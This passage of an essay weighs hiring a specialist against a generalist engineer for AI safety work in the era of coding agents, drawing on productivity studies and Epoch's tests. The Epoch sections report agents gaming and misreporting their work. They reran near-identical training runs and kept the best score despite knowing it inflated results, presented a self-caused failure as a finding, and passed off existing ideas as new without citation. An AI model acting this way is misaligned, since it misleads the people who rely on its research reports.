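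The two sides agree that writing code now takes less work. They disagree about whether coding agents compensate better for a specialist's weak engineering or for a generalist engineer's lack of knowledge about the agenda.

### What employers expect

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave some support to each side. Some teams at the largest AI companies reported that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving toward agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than juniors. They recognized badly designed code and told the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone later had to rewrite the tangled code.

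The organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgment, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Teichman added in a comment that companies still wanted Iterators, who run experiments fast, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. On this evidence, a senior engineer is a good hire now, and someone with research taste may be a better one later. A junior engineer without research taste is a poor hire in both cases.

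Google DeepMind's safety team now tests how well applicants work with coding agents. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah told applicants that all engineering interviews allow unlimited use of coding agents, and that they expected most people who chose not to use them to fail. The first screening interview has no "leetcode", the short programming puzzles that many companies set. Someone who is excellent alone but slow with an agent is therefore at a disadvantage.

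This would also change what Andy Jones's pull-request test measures. In 2021, a substantial pull request to PyTorch showed that its author could write the code. A candidate can now have an agent draft it, so an interviewer learns more by asking why the candidate accepted the draft and what they rejected.

DeepMind's practice fits the engineer's argument slightly better. The team still requires engineering skill of researchers, which it could have stopped doing if agents had made that skill unnecessary. The AI Security Institute's requirement that Model Transparency staff be able to check agents' work also supports that argument. But these are only two employers, and neither has published how well the people it hired this way performed.

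### Whether senior people gain more

Records of programmers' output can test the claim that senior engineers gain more from agents. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same over those months.

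Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that rise was due to AI. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46%, of which about 12% came when a developer first used the tools and the rest as their use accumulated. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

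The average gain after adoption was 27% for ordinary developers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next level up. These differences are broadly in the direction MATS's interviewees would expect, but they were not statistically significant.

Other measurements suggest the opposite. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled three field experiments, covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random subset an early assistant that completes code as they type. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%, and less experienced developers gained more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study of GitHub users, found larger effects among less active developers, though they aren't necessarily junior.

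MATS's interviewees may still be right, because these studies mainly count output. A junior who merges 27% more pull requests looks productive in such data even if a colleague has to rewrite some of them a year later. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become more common at the company that He and colleagues studied, but they are a crude measure of quality and reveal little about whether working code is hard to maintain. For now, an organization has fairly good evidence that agents raise the output of both juniors and seniors, but only impressions that seniors use them better.

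Managers had the largest gain in the company, at 86%. Many had written little code before, and agents apparently let them contribute more. They are probably the closest match in these data to specialists with passable coding skills, since they know what the work is for but lack the time or practice to build it. The comparison supports hiring specialists, but the sample included only 42 managers, they started from a low base, and some had presumably been strong engineers earlier in their careers.

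The age of the code mattered more than the programmer's seniority. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Much research code is new and written for a single experiment, so agents should help most with the work Anthropic wanted engineers for in 2021. Rohin Shah's implementers at Google DeepMind work in conditions more like those of the older repositories. If the pattern carries over, an engineer who can implement a safety measure in a large existing system will keep more of their value than one who builds prototypes quickly.

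### Where the extra code gets stuck

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the increase in code carries through to later stages of software development. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were by then using AI in private. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tool (code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

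| Stage | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't release software themselves. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

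The researchers explain the pattern by human work at each later stage, such as reviewing a change or deciding that a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what arrives from the stage before and the human effort applied to it. An elasticity of 1 or more would mean that enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. At 0.25 it can't. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output $Y$ depends on the code $X$ and the human work $H$ as

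$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with $X$ and $H$ both at 1, so that $Y$ is 1. If agents raise $X$ to 2.8, the multiple for commits, $Y$ rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26. The next table shows how much a team would gain from doubling either input, with and without agents.

| | Without agents | With agents |
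|---|---|---|
| Twice as much code | 21% | 1% |
| Twice as much human work on the next step | 21% | 83% |

So once agents are writing the code, a hire who mainly adds code contributes almost nothing extra, while a hire who helps with the next step is worth about four times as much as before. The exact percentages mean little for a safety team, because the weights are invented and the elasticity comes from public software projects. Agents may also take over part of the next step. Still, value shifts from coding toward the next step whenever the code and the human work can't easily replace each other.

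Which finalist to hire depends on the step that follows coding, so the sums can't settle the choice. In a software company, that step is largely review, which is an engineer's job. On a research team, it also includes checking that the experiment tests what it was meant to test and working out what the result means. A team needs a scientist if its agents produce ten experiments a week that nobody has time to interpret, and an engineer who reads code well if faults in shared code keep making the results wrong.

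Eastwood reports that Demirer advises employers to make teams smaller and put more people on the late stages, where work piles up, by retraining or hiring. A safety team could follow that advice and still prefer either finalist.

#### Review at the company with the mandate

He and colleagues show that human review can fall behind when a company produces more code without adding enough reviewers. Pull requests at their company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

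Since reverts stayed flat, the company may have lost little by this. A research team has more reason to worry, because customers complain when a product breaks, while a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that may end up in a paper. A team that approves code without reading it would have more trouble finding an error like the one in the British study of emergent misalignment.

The tools were cheap compared with salaries. By April 2026 the company was spending an average of $856 a month per developer on its main coding agent, up from $42 the previous July. An interpretability engineer at the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range costs about $26,000 a month in salary alone. A research team may use agents more heavily, but at similar prices, the cost of agents is a poor reason to prefer one finalist to the other.

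### How well agents judge research

The case for hiring specialists also depends on agents being bad at choosing and interpreting research, since otherwise agents could supply that judgment too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against the standard they expect of employees.

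Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

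Newer models had the same weakness in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for a team that wants one agent to check another.

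These results favor hiring for judgment, but not necessarily for knowledge of an agenda. Anyone who opened the empty answers could have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake. Catching it takes a habit of looking at raw data and some suspicion of surprising results, which a good engineer may have even if a specialist doesn't. But a specialist may be better at picking out the key finding, because a result's importance depends on what people in the field already believe, and a specialist is more likely to know that.

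#### Rediscovering a method

A second test by Epoch comes closer to a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave two agents, running on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent paper by human researchers on a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and the agents had no internet access.

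Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after the graders accounted for how much its method slowed training and excluded gains from outside the rules. Both agents reran almost identical training runs and kept the highest-scoring one, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. This works on any noisy measurement, so if someone runs a useless method five times, the best score will on average be more than one standard deviation above its true score. Both write-ups also made existing ideas sound new.

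A general engineer who has run noisy experiments might have caught the reruns by reading the logs. The borrowed ideas would have been harder to catch, because the engineer would need to know the earlier methods or have a reason to look for them. A specialist still helps here even though agents can draw on the literature, because an agent may not cite the papers it uses, and the person reading its report may not know what to ask.

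The test also counts against the premise that implementation now takes little effort. Newer models had probably been trained on the paper and retained its details. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published technique, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and abandoned it after several bad results. Someone who had used the technique would have known that it works and looked for a bug. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

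Knowing the published method was not enough for an agent to make it work. The specialist therefore can't assume that an agent will build whatever they think of, and the engineer can't assume that an agent's reading replaces a specialist's experience. But the test covered only one paper, and the agents worked alone. An organization is hiring a person who will work with an agent, and nobody seems to have run the same test with engineers and specialists directing the agents.

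### Observations that would favor each argument

A team could learn a good deal from its own projects.

| What to look at | Favors the specialist | Favors the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments waiting to start | Few are left, and most are poor ideas | Many good ones wait for someone to check or repair code |
| Code that specialists write with agents | Colleagues reuse it without trouble | Engineers have to rewrite it |
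| Plans that engineers write with agents | They repeat approaches that specialists know have failed | They avoid those approaches about as often as specialists do |
| Pay for new hires | Rises faster for scientists | Rises faster for engineers |

Of these, outsiders have figures only for pay, and the figures are mixed. Anthropic's advertised pay rose in 2026 for interpretability scientists but not for engineers on the same team, as we would expect if the specialist's argument were right. But the company offered reinforcement-learning engineers at least as much as those scientists. Agents may be making some engineers less valuable and others more so.

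The team with two finalists could run a small test before deciding. It could pay both for a week, give them the same agent and the same open question, and ask colleagues to judge the results without knowing who produced them. It should look at the code as well as the conclusions, and ask each finalist which of the agent's suggestions they rejected. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week trials for a similar purpose. A week is long enough to show whether the specialist can get working experiments out of an agent, but not whether the engineer could learn the agenda.

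### How long a skill keeps its premium

A skill may stop being scarce before a new hire has finished learning it. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior execution to fall within two to five years of late 2025, which means between late 2027 and late 2030. A graduate who joins at the end of 2026 and needs a year to become useful would have almost no time before the earlier date, or about three years before the later one. An organization that hires juniors anyway, perhaps because it will need senior engineers in 2030, should probably give them practice at reviewing agents' work from the start.

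Specialists face the same risk over a longer period. A researcher who has already spent three years on one agenda can apply that knowledge as soon as they are hired. Training a newcomer to the same depth would take until the end of 2029, and by then agents may have surpassed that expertise or the field may have dropped the agenda. This is a reason to hire already trained specialists where they exist, and to be careful about promising a general engineer that three years of study will be worthwhile.

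Judgment may not stay scarce either. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard, compared with 65% for the best models a month earlier. However, GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, and the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch has dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model usually does it acceptably in one try. But Epoch was still advertising research jobs in October.

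Skill with agents also takes time to build. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using agents and twice its earlier level after nine, though better models released in those months may explain some of the gain. A finalist who has worked with agents for a year may therefore start well ahead of an equally able one who hasn't. But the other finalist may need only nine months to close most of the gap, so the lead would be a poor reason to turn down someone with much better judgment.
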